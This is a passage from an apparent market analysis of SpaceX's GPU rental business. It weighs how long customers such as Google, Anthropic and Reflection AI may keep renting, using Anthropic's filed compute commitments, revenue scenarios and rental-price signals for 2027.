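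Google has promised much of its future capacity to others, including Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google at $121.3 billion. When Google installs chips for Anthropic, it reduces Anthropic's need to rent from SpaceX, but it also uses sites and electricity that could have served Google's own products. Google and Anthropic may therefore stop renting from SpaceX at different times.

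Google can leave from 1 January 2027, but price gives it only a mild reason to do so. Its rate of $11.50 an hour is about 6% above the late-November price of a B300. Paying that market price would save Google around $50 million a month out of $920 million. That is enough to justify asking for a discount, but hardly enough to justify moving a running service to another data center.

### Anthropic: large orders, most of them for later

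Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed total commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table lists Anthropic's main sources of capacity other than SpaceX. The sizes of the Amazon and Google deals come from inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The figure for Anthropic Direct, the company's plan to lease its own chips and data centers, comes from Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

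| Supplier | Capacity | Commitment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW of Amazon's Trainium chips | At least $110.0 billion | Signed April 2026, over ten years |
| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of Google's TPU chips | At least $121.3 billion to Google | 2027 to 2031 |
| Microsoft | Up to 1 GW, agreed in November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | As Microsoft delivers it |
| AMD | First gigawatt | Subject to conditions | First half of 2027 |
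| TeraWulf | 401 MW site | Twenty-year lease | From late 2027 |
| Anthropic Direct | Leased chips in dedicated data centers | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | First commitments around 30 September 2026 |

Some rows overlap, because Anthropic leases part of its TPU capacity directly.

If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. SpaceX supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity, because it charges more than the other suppliers. By the end of September Anthropic had about 0.6 gigawatts from SpaceX. If Anthropic paid its other suppliers $16 per watt per year, the remaining $4.8 billion it spent that quarter bought about 1.2 gigawatts, and SpaceX supplied a third of the total capacity. SpaceX's share is lower still if Amazon and Google charge less than that for their own chips.

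By December, Anthropic's larger fee should pay for around 0.9 gigawatts at SpaceX. That would be less than a tenth of Anthropic's total once Amazon, Google and AMD have delivered the capacity in the table. 22V Research expects Nvidia's share of the chips in Anthropic's fleet to peak in 2027, and custom chips from Broadcom to make up more than 70% of the fleet by the end of the decade, but SpaceX has decided to build only with Nvidia. Forlini says Anthropic has developed software to assign jobs to different kinds of chips at different suppliers, so it can move its work fairly easily.

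Anthropic told investors that Anthropic Direct would let it "backfill" short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors concludes that SpaceX is the first supplier Anthropic would drop. That reasoning is sound, because Anthropic can leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice but owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity they deliver. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that such commitments would squeeze Anthropic's margins if customer demand slowed. In that case, giving up the SpaceX capacity would be the quickest way to cut costs.

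Whether Anthropic can do without SpaceX's computing power in 2027 depends on how fast it grows. Cape Fear Advisors gives two scenarios for Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters from October 2026. The table assumes that Anthropic keeps spending 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, as it did in the third quarter.

| Path | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing needed ($ billion) | Compared with the $70.7 billion due |
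|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 81.7 | 47 | 23 more than it needs |
| Growth at the third-quarter rate | 193.6 | 112 | 42 less than it needs |

On the slower path, Anthropic has ordered more capacity than it can use, and SpaceX is the obvious place to cut. On the faster path, it needs more capacity at short notice, and few suppliers besides SpaceX could offer that much. The comparison is crude because payments are not due exactly when capacity comes into use. But the range is so wide that even Anthropic probably could not tell in December whether it would still need SpaceX a year later.

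Delays at other suppliers would also keep Anthropic renting from SpaceX. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either can be ended early or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding money or a site. The commitment to Lambda, for example, includes $34.9 billion that lapses if Lambda fails to secure its lease. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027. Anthropic could therefore leave SpaceX months before it knew whether much of the replacement capacity would exist.

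Musk believes many of these suppliers will fail. On 25 October he wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers, and he predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. If he is right, SpaceX will face less competition. But lenders still finance the largest projects. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, describes a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. Broadcom supports $30 billion of it, and investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that support. Small neoclouds may well struggle to borrow while Anthropic's own credit attracts enough money to build capacity that replaces SpaceX's.

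### Reflection AI: as long as investors pay

Reflection AI owes SpaceX $1.8 billion a year in rent. Until it builds a business that can cover this, it has to keep raising the money from investors.

Reflection's plan to publish the weights of its models makes this harder, because it must earn its income from services around them. If it releases a model that rivals the best, investors will probably fund more training. Otherwise, it may have to give up the GPUs even while computing power is scarce. Outsiders could infer little about the wider market from its departure, since SpaceX could easily find another tenant for so few chips in a shortage.

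### Cheaper AI can cut or raise demand for chips

AI developers keep looking for ways to do the same work with less computing power. Anthropic reported such efficiency gains for the third quarter in its amended filing, which Cape Fear Advisors quotes. If each answer cost a tenth as much, a company that needed the same number of answers at the same quality could cut its spending by 90%.

People usually find more uses for something when it gets cheaper. If AI users didn't, demand for chips would collapse. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because efficient engines were worth using in more places. If the cost of an AI answer falls to a tenth and people ask for more than ten times as many answers, total spending goes up. Agents make such an increase plausible, since one request can set off hundreds of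 steps. Developers also put some of the savings into larger models that do harder work.

So far, spending has risen. Anthropic's computing bill grew by more than three-quarters in the same quarter it reported those efficiency gains. This could change once AI is good enough for most ordinary tasks, because many customers would then choose a small, cheap model over the best one.

Musk argued that falling costs would help rents hold up. He said the "intelligence per watt" of AI was rising rapidly, so each watt would become more useful, even in an old H100. That is true for a customer with unlimited work to do, but one with a fixed amount of work would need fewer watts and could return its oldest GPUs first. Anthropic's decision on the H200s fits the second case, though Anthropic was also taking newer chips from SpaceX at the time.

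### Signs to watch in 2027

| Sign | Renting lasts longer if | Renting ends sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Google's contract, from 1 January | Google adds GPUs | Google gives notice or gets a lower price |
| Anthropic's agreements, from January and March | Anthropic extends its minimum periods again | Anthropic gives notice, or reports less short-term computing |
| The 50,000 H200s, early 2027 | A new tenant pays $5 an hour or more | They go for less or stand idle |
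| Rents for Blackwell GPUs | They recover toward the October peak | They keep falling as Rubin chips arrive |
| AMD's first gigawatt and the first Google–Broadcom TPUs | Deliveries slip | Deliveries arrive on time |

Rental prices will give the earliest warning, because Ornn and others publish them often, while a customer's notice to SpaceX could stay private for months. A fall in prices for old chips alone would be normal, but a fall for large clusters of the newest chips would be much worse for SpaceX, because Musk says those are getting more expensive.

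SpaceX's executives have preferred contracts of about six months, which let the company charge more at renewal if rents rise. If they start offering large customers contracts of several years at a lower price, they probably think rents have peaked.
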